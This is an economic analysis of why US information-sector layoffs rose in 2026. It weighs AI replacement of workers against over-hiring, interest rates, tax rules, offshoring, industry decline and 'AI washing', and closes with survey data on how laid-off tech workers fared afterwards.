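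Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this far below 1 means the two mostly have to grow together.

A simplified version of their model shows how strong the limit is. Suppose code and the human work that follows it have equal weight, and both start at 1:

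output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. A company with unlimited code could do without people who only write code, but it would still need about four-fifths of the human work that comes after coding to match its old output.

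The study's data come from public code, so they are limited evidence about the software that companies build for their own use. The researchers also checked four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no rise in total use of new apps during their first three months. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Either way, a company that can't find users for extra software has more reason to use its productivity gain to cut costs, including staff.

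It isn't clear which programmers such a company could do without. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research on about 160,000 developers in which the less experienced used AI most but the experienced got the productivity gains. A study by He and colleagues, using more recent data, found that junior and senior engineers had similar gains.

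### What AI agents finish without help

Even AI companies, which use some of the most capable agents, get uneven results. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success rates varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

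Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast progress, but someone still has to find and redo the failed tasks, which takes time even when a failure is obvious. Longer tasks need more help. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that in OpenAI's earlier figures, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Those success rates also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

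The agents aren't a cheap substitute for staff at this level of use. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but another company would. The software company in He and colleagues' study spent only $856 a month per developer on its main coding tool.

OpenAI's figures describe tasks, not jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same point about the company's September data, which measured how much work researchers handed to agents rather than how many researchers the agents could replace. AI may replace future hires before it replaces current employees, which would reduce hiring without adding to layoffs. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's latest model over a human research intern for most tasks.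 The Information expected human internships there to be scarce.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the most detailed study of AI and employment, finds the same pattern across the economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, three Stanford economists, used ADP payroll records that run to June 2026 and cover 3.5 million to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate, then compared workers of the same age across the groups.

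Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4%.

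The gap opened through hiring. After 2022, the rate at which young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. Widespread replacement would have raised that rate.

That result doesn't rule out more layoffs, because separations include resignations. Dismissals can rise while the total separation rate holds steady or falls, as happened in the information sector in June 2026.

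Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI, with data from the AI company Anthropic that separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly had AI do the task, and was flat or rising where AI mainly helped the worker. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, though the researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

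Education is the most serious rival explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and graduates may have had a worse few years for reasons unrelated to AI. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. They reply that AI may affect graduates more, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

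Exposed occupations had also begun to decline relative to others before ChatGPT. For young workers, their relative position improved by about 13 points early in the pandemic and has since worsened by about 30. The end of a temporary boom could explain the first 13 points of that fall, which reversed the earlier gain, but it can't easily explain the other 17 or so, which took exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position.

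Another objection is that ADP's customers aren't typical. The sample contains few very small firms. In the national American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, small enough to be chance, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP sample. According to the paper, the direction is the same and government administrative data show a consistent pattern. Still, the 19% may well overstate the national gap.

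Leaving out information-sector companies and IT contractors hardly changes the findings, so a slump in technology hiring is unlikely to explain them. This also means the study is about young office workers in general, and it gives no separate estimate for the sector that had the 63,000 layoffs.

### Other studies of hiring and pay

Other research suggests that AI affects hiring, though the results conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

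Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They used the government's monthly household survey and compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. When they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, the graduates' rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still hadn't risen significantly.

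Both results can be true. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed, and a problem that affects graduates with certain degrees can be hidden in an average for all graduates. We can learn little from either study about experienced staff who lose their jobs.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs among workers of all ages than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The institute says the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". Its estimate depends on the old trend continuing, and it accepts that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the gap. The institute also found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below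 its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the economy was almost unchanged.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared pay and employment in 321 occupations with high or low AI use from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the high-use group after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. This conflicts with the Stanford study, which found a gap in young people's employment but little difference in base pay. The drop in wage growth was largest for service workers and absent for top earners, which is hard to reconcile with AI replacing well-paid engineers.

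### Why national job data show so little

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has tracked whether the mix of occupations in the United States is changing. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the jobs most at risk should make up a shrinking share of employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the lab's first results, which showed a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

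Friedman objects in *AI and jobs* that official job categories miss changes within a role. A programmer who now spends the day checking AI's code is still counted as a programmer, so the data are not good evidence that AI has changed nothing. This matters less for layoffs, because an employer that dismisses a programmer has one fewer on its payroll, even if the remaining programmers' work has changed.

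A bigger weakness of the Yale method for judging the June layoffs is that the information sector is so small that the national mix of occupations would barely change even if AI replaced many of its workers. A laid-off programmer who found similar work at a bank wouldn't change the mix at all.

In a Bloomberg story that The Straits Times republished, Ryan Nunn, the lab's research director, said he didn't yet see an impact from AI. He noted that layoffs in finance had not risen unusually in 2026, which suggested that any effect there was coming from companies hiring more slowly and not replacing people who left. That reasoning doesn't apply to the information sector, where layoffs did rise.

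### Evidence about the people who lost jobs

The most direct evidence on layoffs comes from California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence that graduates in AI-exposed occupations there had higher layoff rates. The California Policy Lab, a research group at the University of California, tracks unemployment claims by occupation. Bloomberg's story in The Straits Times reports that claims from highly exposed workers stayed elevated in the information sector and were most concentrated in finance and insurance.

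The researchers said that AI's effects "may be starting to surface", but that statewide claims didn't show widespread job losses from AI. A high share of exposed workers among the claims isn't enough to show that AI replaced them, because software companies and banks employ many people in exposed occupations. Any round of layoffs there, whatever its cause, would produce many claims from these workers. A rise in exposed workers' share of claims compared with their share of jobs at the same companies would be better evidence.

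AI can also lead to dismissals without replacing anyone. He and colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. JOLTS counts such dismissals as layoffs.

JOLTS doesn't record laid-off workers' occupations, but payroll figures show where the sector lost jobs. In the year to June 2026, publishing, which includes software companies, lost only 0.6% of its jobs, compared with about 4% in computing infrastructure and 9.5% in film and sound recording. If AI were replacing programmers on a large scale, software publishing should be among the first industries to shrink. Growth at some software companies could have offset cuts at others, and the publishing category also includes newspapers, but the largest losses were in industries where coding tools would have less effect.

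The official data don't show how many employers refilled the jobs. The sector hired more people in June than it laid off, but the new hires may be doing different work, as when a company dismisses a support worker and hires an AI engineer. The data also don't show whether work moved abroad. If a company closes a team in Seattle and opens one in Bangalore, JOLTS records US layoffs and no US hires, just as it would if software had taken over the work.

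Output held up at Meta, the one large company where the timing allows a rough check. Meta expected most of its laid-off staff to be gone by the end of September, and its third-quarter revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier. But ad sales in a given quarter don't depend much on recruiters or on engineers building next year's products, so Meta may have stopped doing some of the work rather than giving it to AI.

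### How many layoffs could replacement explain?

AI wouldn't have to replace many people to explain the rise in layoffs. On the revised figures, the sector laid off 18,000 more people in June 2026 than in June 2025, or about 0.6% of its jobs. If AI lets a company release the same amount of software with 23% fewer developers, companies employing a total of about 78,000 developers could account for the whole increase by making that cut in one month. Studies of the entire labour market would probably miss a change that small.

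The timing at the start of the year also fits. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Layoffs were already high in January 2026 in the information sector, which employs many programmers, and programming is the work that AI does best.

But that company took ten months to double its output, with generous budgets and a chief technology officer pushing for it. Few employers could have gained enough from the new tools by January to manage with far fewer people. Employers could have laid off staff because they expected such gains, but in that case AI wasn't yet doing the work.

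The replacement argument is harder to reconcile with the second half of the year. OpenAI's agents kept improving until October. But layoffs in the information sector fell in July, and technology companies announced far fewer cuts from July to November than in the same months a year earlier. If better AI had been the main cause of the layoffs, layoffs should have kept rising, unless companies had already made the easiest cuts.

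AI is probably still replacing some workers, particularly in programming and customer support. Pooja Sriram, an economist at Barclays, told Bloomberg that some of the cuts could be "productivity replacing workers". But she kept hearing about companies cutting costs because they had committed so much money to AI.

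## What else could explain the layoffs?

The best alternative explanation is that technology companies were still cutting staff they had over-hired during the pandemic, but those cuts peaked in 2023. High interest rates and an unfavourable tax rule also did most of their harm before 2026. Film and telecoms account for most of the jobs the information sector lost in the year to June 2026, but both were already shrinking when layoffs were low. None of these explains on its own why layoffs rose in 2026, though each may have made companies more willing to lay off staff.

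The timing of the layoffs helps test other explanations. The sector's average monthly layoff rate dropped to 1.0% in the first half of 2024, then roughly doubled by the first half of 2026. A pressure that eased after 2023 or 2024 can't easily explain the rise, unless it took years to affect layoffs.

### Correcting the pandemic hiring boom

When people moved their work, shopping and entertainment online in 2020, technology companies hired as if the growth would last. Alphabet grew from about 119,000 employees at the end of 2019 to 190,000 at the end of 2022, and Microsoft grew from 144,000 to 221,000 between June 2019 and June 2022. Growth then slowed, leaving many companies with more staff than they needed.

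The two companies that press reports most often linked to the 2026 layoffs have very different histories. The table gives their approximate headcounts, for December at Meta (June in 2026) and for May at Oracle:

| Company | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 45,000 | 86,000 | 67,000 | 75,000 |
| Oracle | 136,000 | 143,000 | 164,000 | 141,000 |

Meta clearly over-hired, but it had cut its workforce by 22% by the end of 2023. It then started hiring again and had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, 6% more than a year earlier. Its June 2026 headcount of 75,000 still includes about 8,000 people it laid off in May. Without them Meta would have about 67,000 employees, the same as in 2023, so the 2026 cut roughly reversed the hiring of 2024 and 2025. The company also had plenty of business, with revenue of $117.1 billion in the first half of 2026, about as much as in the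 whole of 2022.

Oracle's headcount hardly grew during the pandemic. It jumped in the year to May 2023 because Oracle bought Cerner, a health-records company, so the later cuts may have more to do with that purchase than with over-hiring.

Industry-wide layoff totals also suggest that the main correction was over. The data company Crunchbase counted about 93,000 layoffs at US technology companies in 2022 and 191,000 in 2023, according to TechTarget's *AI, economic pressures and other causes of Big Tech layoffs* (2026). The total halved to about 96,000 in 2024, but it rose by a third to 127,000 in 2025, when layoffs from a correction that was running its course would have kept falling.

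Old over-hiring could still cause new layoffs. Resignations in the information sector fell sharply over the year to June 2026, so companies could rely less on people quitting to reduce surplus staff. Managers may also tolerate surplus staff until something else puts pressure on the budget. In that case, over-hiring would explain why a company had people it could spare, but not why it dismissed them in 2026 rather than 2024.

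Hourly earnings in the information sector rose 5.2% in the year to August, against 3.1% across the economy, according to Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026). If the sector simply had too many people, pay should be growing slowly. Part of the increase could have come from dismissing lower-paid workers. If five people earn $30 an hour and five earn $70, dismissing one of the lower-paid raises the average by about 4% without anyone getting a rise. Demand for programmers also seems to have held up. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that online job advertisements for software developers had grown faster over the past year than those for other occupations.

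### Interest rates, investors and the wider economy

Higher interest rates make distant profits less valuable. At 1% interest, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $91 today, but at 5% it is worth about $61. Investors who had accepted losses from fast-growing technology companies therefore began asking for profits sooner, and wages are one of the quickest costs to cut.

Higher interest rates are a good explanation for the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in 2023. But the sector's layoff rate was lowest in the first half of 2024, when interest rates were at their peak. By December 2025 the Federal Reserve had cut its rate to between 3.5% and 3.75%, and the next month the layoff rate reached 2.5%.

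Interest costs can still rise while rates fall if a company borrows much more. Analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs compared companies that had recently announced layoffs with others in the same industries. Clifford (2025) reports in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* that the companies making cuts had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs, and slower profit growth. The analysts suspected that some layoffs were really meant to offset those costs. Their comparison covers public companies in general in 2025, so it doesn't establish what happened in the information sector in June 2026, but it suggests that interest rates and AI spending can be part of the same explanation. Microsoft warns investors in its annual report that changes in interest rates or investor sentiment could raise the cost of funding its AI infrastructure.

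Meta's profit margins were under growing pressure. Its revenue rose 28% in the second quarter of 2026, but its costs rose 55%, so its operating margin fell to 31%, from 43% a year earlier. Without severance and a large legal charge, the margin would still have fallen to about 37%. An analyst estimated that Meta's layoffs would save $3 billion a year, which would raise the margin by only about one percentage point.

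General economic trouble could also explain the layoffs. The newsletter Briefs points to tariffs and higher costs from the war with Iran. Axios' *CEO confidence remains weak, new survey finds* (2026) reports that business confidence fell after the United States attacked Iran in late February and had only partly recovered by July. The war can't explain January's layoffs, which came before it. A general slowdown should also have hit other industries, but outside technology and government, announced job cuts fell by 29% in the first eight months of 2026.

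### The tax on research salaries

A tax change that took effect in the 2022 tax year made it more expensive to employ programmers. Until then, a company could deduct the full cost of research from its taxable income in the year it spent the money. The change, part of a 2017 law, required companies to spread the deduction over five years for research in the United States and 15 years for research abroad, and it counted software development as research.

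Suppose a company has $10 million in revenue and spends all of it on the salaries of US programmers, so it makes no profit. Under the 2022 rule, it could deduct only 10% of those salaries in the first year, because the law treated the spending as happening halfway through the year. That left a taxable profit of $9 million and a tax bill of $1.89 million at the 21% federal rate. A small company with little cash might have to lay off staff to pay it.

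The burden was heaviest at the start. If the company kept spending $10 million a year, its deductions would grow as each year's salaries were added to the earlier ones:

| Year under the 2022 rule | Deduction | Taxable profit | Federal tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1 million | $9 million | $1.89 million |
| 2023 | $3 million | $7 million | $1.47 million |
| 2024 | $5 million | $5 million | $1.05 million |
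| 2025 | $7 million | $3 million | $0.63 million |
| 2026 | $9 million | $1 million | $0.21 million |

In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, starting with the 2025 tax year. It also let companies deduct what was left of their 2022 to 2024 research costs over one or two years. These changes should have made programmers cheaper to employ just before layoffs rose, so the old tax rule is the weakest of the rival explanations for the 2026 layoffs.

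As an example of the easing, Meta paid $2.0 billion in cash income tax in the first half of 2026, down from $5.5 billion a year earlier. The $3.5 billion drop is more than its layoffs were expected to save in a year, although the research deduction may account for only part of the drop.

The 2025 law may also have encouraged layoffs by letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers immediately, when they previously had to spread part of it over several years. That made data centres cheaper relative to staff and gave companies another reason to move money from payroll to data centres.

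### Moving the work abroad

Moving a job to a country with lower pay saves money without any help from AI, and JOLTS can't distinguish it from automation.

A company can move work abroad and adopt AI in a single plan, and the clearest recent examples are Australian. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the airline Qantas planned to cut 850 jobs and send some office work overseas as part of an "AI-driven overhaul". A union accused Qantas of using AI to "launder" the cuts. The phone company Telstra cut roles in its AI joint venture and moved some of the work to India. These cases don't show how often US companies did the same.

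Companies have been sending computing work abroad for decades, so offshoring could explain the rise in layoffs only if it sped up around the start of 2026. Tax rules discouraged that, because after July 2025 a company could deduct a US programmer's salary at once but still had to spread the deduction for a foreign programmer's salary over 15 years. Oracle also sent termination emails to staff in both India and the United States, which we wouldn't expect if it was mainly moving American jobs to India.

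### The long decline of film, telecoms and broadcasting

The information sector includes industries that were losing jobs long before companies began spending heavily on AI. Streaming has taken viewers from cinemas and television channels, and phone companies need fewer people to maintain their networks and staff their shops. Film and telecoms together lost 59,300 jobs in the year to June 2026, about 65% of the sector's total loss.

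A slow decline explains why the sector has many layoffs in an ordinary month, but not why it had so many more in 2026. Telecoms and media companies announced far fewer cuts in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. Film crew layoffs are harder to rule out as an explanation because companies rarely announce the ones that come at the end of a shoot.

Film is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the increase was so large. The sector's layoff rate was about 0.8 percentage points higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, or roughly 22,000 extra layoffs a month. Over six months, that is more than 130,000 layoffs, equal to about 40% of all film and sound-recording jobs. Film could in principle account for that many, since one person can be laid off from several productions. For June alone, when the sector had 18,000 more layoffs than in June 2025, a few big productions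 finishing at once could have made a real difference.

### The charge of "AI washing"

Critics accuse some companies of "AI washing", or presenting ordinary cost-cutting as a result of AI. In January 2026, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected that companies were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", as Fortune reported, when the real cause might be past over-hiring.

*Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the same accusation. Altman is in a good position to know what AI can do, but he also has an interest in AI not being blamed for unemployment, because his company sells it. Tech Brew noted that Altman and other technology executives softened their warnings about job losses in 2026 as public opinion of AI got worse.

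Erika McEntarfer, a labour economist at Stanford and former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told TechTarget that a company without AI agents ready to do the work is "not really laying people off because of AI". *A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026), by the research firm Gartner, estimates that AI productivity gains directly led to less than 1% of layoffs in 2025.

A company that attributes layoffs to AI instead of falling sales seems forward-looking rather than weak. Fortune (2026) quotes a guest at a dinner for chief executives as saying, "I'd rather focus on AI than falling demand." Blaming tariffs also carries a political risk. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, told Built In that the Trump administration could attack a company for doing so, and he called AI "the least bad reason" to give.

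The reasons employers gave for job cuts in 2025 are consistent with that. Employers blamed AI for more than 54,000 cuts and tariffs for fewer than 8,000, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. They were more willing to admit to economic trouble, attributing 245,000 cuts in the first 11 months of 2025 to market and economic conditions (Fortune, 2026).

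The Daily Upside reports a December 2025 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a website for job seekers. 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced some roles, but 45% said it had partly reduced their need for new hires, so emphasising AI isn't necessarily lying. Hiring managers also don't usually write the announcements that investors read.

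### Did investors reward companies for naming AI?

If companies name AI to please investors, it hasn't worked on average. The usual counterexample is the payments company Block, whose shares jumped 24% after it announced cuts in February. But one company's share price can move for many reasons, so researchers use event studies, which compare how shares moved just after many announcements with how they would normally have moved.

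Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, examined with colleagues hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. Ma's Fortune article, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), reports that the average return after the layoff announcements was close to zero. The reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases.

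Goldman Sachs found a worse result for recent layoffs. Shares fell by an average of 2% when companies gave harmless-sounding reasons such as automation, and by more when they cited restructuring. This gives Cohan's phrase some support, since naming automation may limit a fall in the share price even if it doesn't raise the price. The comparison isn't conclusive, because companies that cite restructuring may be in deeper trouble to begin with.

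CNBC found, according to a summary by Briefs, that 13 of 23 large companies that had linked layoffs to AI had lower share prices by mid-May 2026, with an average fall of about 25%. The count appears more damning but is weaker evidence than an event study, because it uses raw prices over long periods, in which a bad quarter or a general fall in software shares could easily outweigh any effect of the layoffs. The 25% average also leaves out how much the other ten companies gained.

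Poor returns don't disprove AI washing, because executives may expect a jump like Block's and not get one, or may be trying to impress their boards rather than the market. However, the studies do show that investors don't reliably reward companies that blame their layoffs on AI.

### Reasons to deny AI's role

By August 2026, companies also had good reasons to keep AI out of their announcements. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) describes how chief executives stopped boasting about AI's role in job cuts. In 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said AI had helped reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. A year later the online marketplace Etsy said its 220 cuts "weren't driven by AI", and Patreon, a site where fans pay artists, denied that it was cutting a fifth of its staff because AI could replace them. Both acknowledged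 that AI was changing how they worked.

Public opinion helps explain the change. In an August poll by CBS News and YouGov, 61% of US adults expected AI to mean fewer economic opportunities for most people. Andy Challenger told Axios that a reputation for replacing employees with software can "taint a company". Ma and colleagues also found that employees' workplace reviews were much more negative when the reviews discussed AI, and that productivity tended to be lower where employees felt worse about AI. A company that wants its remaining staff to use AI has reason not to say that AI replaced their colleagues.

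David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), warned of "serious repercussions" if regulators decide that a company has misled investors about the reasons for its layoffs. This risk gives cautious companies a reason to say less about AI, even when it contributed to their layoffs.

Employers' stated reasons can therefore overstate or understate AI's role. The number of cuts they attributed to AI fell by about two-thirds in August, the same month Axios described their new caution about citing it. Some of that drop may reflect a change in how employers described layoffs rather than in what caused them.

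### When AI takes the budget but not the task

A layoff that pays for chips is still an effect of AI if the company would otherwise have kept the employee, even though nobody has automated the work. *AI isn't killing jobs yet* (Brady, 2026) argues that chief executives are using layoffs to fund an AI "arms race". This argument responds to much of the AI washing charge. Gartner's estimate of less than 1% counts only layoffs that followed from productivity gains, and one of its analysts says many companies are cutting jobs "in favor of AI investments".

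Ma and colleagues found some companies that laid off staff before investing in AI, to free up money for it. They also found that announcements of AI-related job cuts and announcements of AI investment rose together. Ma considers this unlikely to be a coincidence, but a fashion for talking about AI could increase both. The cases where layoffs came first are better evidence, though Ma's article doesn't give a count of them.

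A company can also shift money from some employees to others. Meta's cost of paying staff in shares rose from $9.0 billion in the first half of 2025 to $13.7 billion in the first half of 2026, while its headcount fell by 1%. That half-year cost rose by more than the layoffs were expected to save in a full year. Meta may be paying heavily for scarce AI researchers, but the cost also depends on its share price when it granted the shares.

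### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations are compatible. A company might have hired too many people in 2021, lost few of them to resignation, and kept them until its spending on data centres began to reduce its profits. Over-hiring would then help explain whom it dismissed, and AI spending would help explain why it dismissed them in 2026. If the company would have kept everyone had either factor been absent, every layoff depended on both, so the layoffs can't be divided into a percentage caused by AI and a percentage caused by over-hiring.

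Other combinations of explanations are harder to defend. If a company hires abroad for the same work, AI hasn't taken over that work. If it would have made the same cuts without the AI boom, attributing them to AI is AI washing, even if the company later spends the savings on chips.

Comparing companies could separate the explanations, because each predicts a different pattern of cuts:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
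|---|---|
| Pandemic over-hiring | The deepest cuts at companies that grew fastest from 2020 to 2022 and never shrank |
| Interest rates | The deepest cuts at companies with large debts to refinance, whether or not they invest in AI |
| Work moved abroad | New foreign staff at the same company, in the same occupations |
| Decline of film and telecoms | Extra layoffs concentrated in those industries |
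| Paying for AI | The deepest cuts where AI spending strains cash most, including in jobs AI can't do |
| Replacement by AI | Cuts in jobs whose tasks AI now does, with steady output and no new hires for the same work |

Employers report each worker's wages to state unemployment-insurance offices every quarter, so researchers could use these records to see when a laid-off worker joined the company and whether its payroll recovered. But most states don't record occupations, so it's hard to tell whether a new employee is doing a laid-off worker's old job. To check for offshoring, researchers would need companies to publish their headcounts by country and occupation.

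The Bureau of Labor Statistics used to collect some of the missing information. Its Mass Layoff Statistics programme asked employers why they had made large layoffs and whether they had moved the work elsewhere, but budget cuts ended the programme in 2013.

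## What happens to technology workers after a layoff?

Most laid-off technology workers find another job, but some search for more than six months. In January 2026, 77% of long-serving employees who had lost information-sector jobs in the previous three years were working again, compared with 66% across all industries. People who had worked for IT contractors and other professional firms had more trouble finding work. These figures come from a survey conducted before the June 2026 layoffs.

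### The official survey of displaced workers

Every two years, BLS asks a sample of households whether anyone aged 20 or over lost a job in the previous three calendar years. It counts people as displaced if their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. This definition is narrower than "layoffs and discharges" in JOLTS because it leaves out people fired for misconduct and those whose seasonal job ended. Most results cover only "long-tenured" workers, who had been with their employer for at least three years.

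According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 3.3 million long-tenured workers lost their jobs this way from 2023 to 2025, 746,000 more than from 2021 to 2023. The table compares what they were doing in January 2026 with what the earlier group was doing in January 2024. It combines data from the bureau's *Table 4. Long-tenured displaced workers by industry and class of worker* and *Worker Displacement* (2024).

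| Industry of the lost job | Survey date | Displaced workers | Employed | Unemployed | Neither working nor looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | January 2024 | 2,578,000 | 65.7% | 16.1% | 18.2% |
| All industries | January 2026 | 3,324,000 | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Information | January 2024 | 111,000 | 47.1% | 16.3% | 36.6% |
| Information | January 2026 | 108,000 | 76.8% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
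| Professional and technical services | January 2024 | 268,000 | 59.7% | 20.3% | 20.1% |
| Professional and technical services | January 2026 | 389,000 | 59.4% | 31.0% | 9.6% |

The share of displaced information workers with a job rose by almost 30 percentage points, which BLS reports as a real increase. The exact share is much less certain. The survey covers about 60,000 households, so the estimate of 108,000 displaced information workers is based on perhaps 50 respondents. The margin of error for a group that small is about 10 points either way, so the sector's lead over the national average could be mostly chance. BLS also changed its industry classification between the two surveys.

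The 108,000 are a small share of the people who lost jobs in the sector. At the layoff rates of those three years, JOLTS would have counted more than a million layoffs. The table leaves out recent hires and film crews on short contracts, who may have found it easier or harder to get new work.

IT contractors are counted in professional and technical services, along with lawyers and accountants. About the same share of laid-off workers in this group had found work as two years earlier, but the share still looking rose from 20% to 31%. A smaller share had stopped looking, so the higher unemployment doesn't mean employers were hiring fewer of them.

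Whether people find work again also seems to depend on why they lost their jobs. In January 2024, 58% of people whose position had been abolished were working again, compared with about 70% of those who lost their jobs because of a closure or a lack of work. Abolished positions accounted for 44% of displacements in the 2026 survey, up from 38%. Many technology layoffs probably belong in this category, because the companies are still in business and have plenty of customers.

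The next survey is due in January 2028. It should cover job losses from 2025 to 2027, including those of June 2026.

### How long the search takes, and what severance covers

In August 2025, half of the information sector's 118,000 unemployed people had been looking for work for 11.9 weeks or more, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A-37. Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*. The average was higher, at 30.2 weeks, because some had been looking for a very long time. About 35% had been looking for at least 27 weeks.

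These figures measure searches still in progress, so each search will end up longer than recorded. But a monthly survey is also more likely to include a long search than a short one, since someone who finds a job in two weeks may never appear in it. The 11.9 weeks could therefore be longer or shorter than the typical search after a layoff. The figures also include people who quit.

Severance at the larger companies can last through a search of that length. When Meta laid off 11,000 people in 2022, Mark Zuckerberg promised them 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for each year of service in his letter to staff. In his letter to Block staff in February 2026, Jack Dorsey offered 20 weeks of salary plus one week per year of service, six months of health cover and $5,000. An employee with five years of service would have received 26 weeks of pay at Meta and 25 at Block.

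Meta's 2026 severance averaged about $147,500 per person, roughly equal to the estimated cost of employing someone there for 20 to 36 weeks. Most people would find a job before their severance ran out if their searches took as long as those in the 2025 data, but roughly a third of the sector's unemployed workers had already been looking for longer than Block's package would last.

About 45% of long-tenured displaced workers received written advance notice. After allowing for sampling error, they were no more likely to be working in January 2026 than those who received none.

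### Pay in the next job

Across all industries, 49% of people who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones were earning at least as much in January 2026 as in their old jobs, down from 62% in January 2024.

Information workers did somewhat better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* gives pay comparisons for about 45,000 of them who were back in full-time work. About 60% earned at least as much as before, and almost half earned at least 20% more. But these percentages are based on only about 20 survey respondents, so a few different answers would change them considerably.

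Pay comparisons for professional and business services cover a larger group, 178,000 people. Of these, 57% earned at least as much as before, while 30% earned at least 20% less. All these comparisons leave out people who hadn't found full-time work, who may have lost the most.

The survey's published results don't show which industries hired them. Some may have left the technology industry but kept doing the same kind of work. *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026), from the IT training and certification company CompTIA, reports that technology employment was growing in other industries.

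### Goldman Sachs on lasting losses

People who have lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei produced both estimates from the official displaced-worker survey, using a sample of more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025.

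Everyone in both groups lost their job, so the comparison measures only the extra difficulty of coming from an exposed occupation. It excludes the harm that any job loss does. The total loss would be larger in a comparison with people who were never laid off.

"AI-exposed" describes a worker's occupation, not the reason for the layoff. The survey has no question about AI, so a programmer laid off only because the employer had hired too many people still counts as exposed. A general slump in office hiring could also lengthen the job search for everyone in these occupations. The result therefore shows that people from exposed occupations had a harder time, but not that AI took their jobs.

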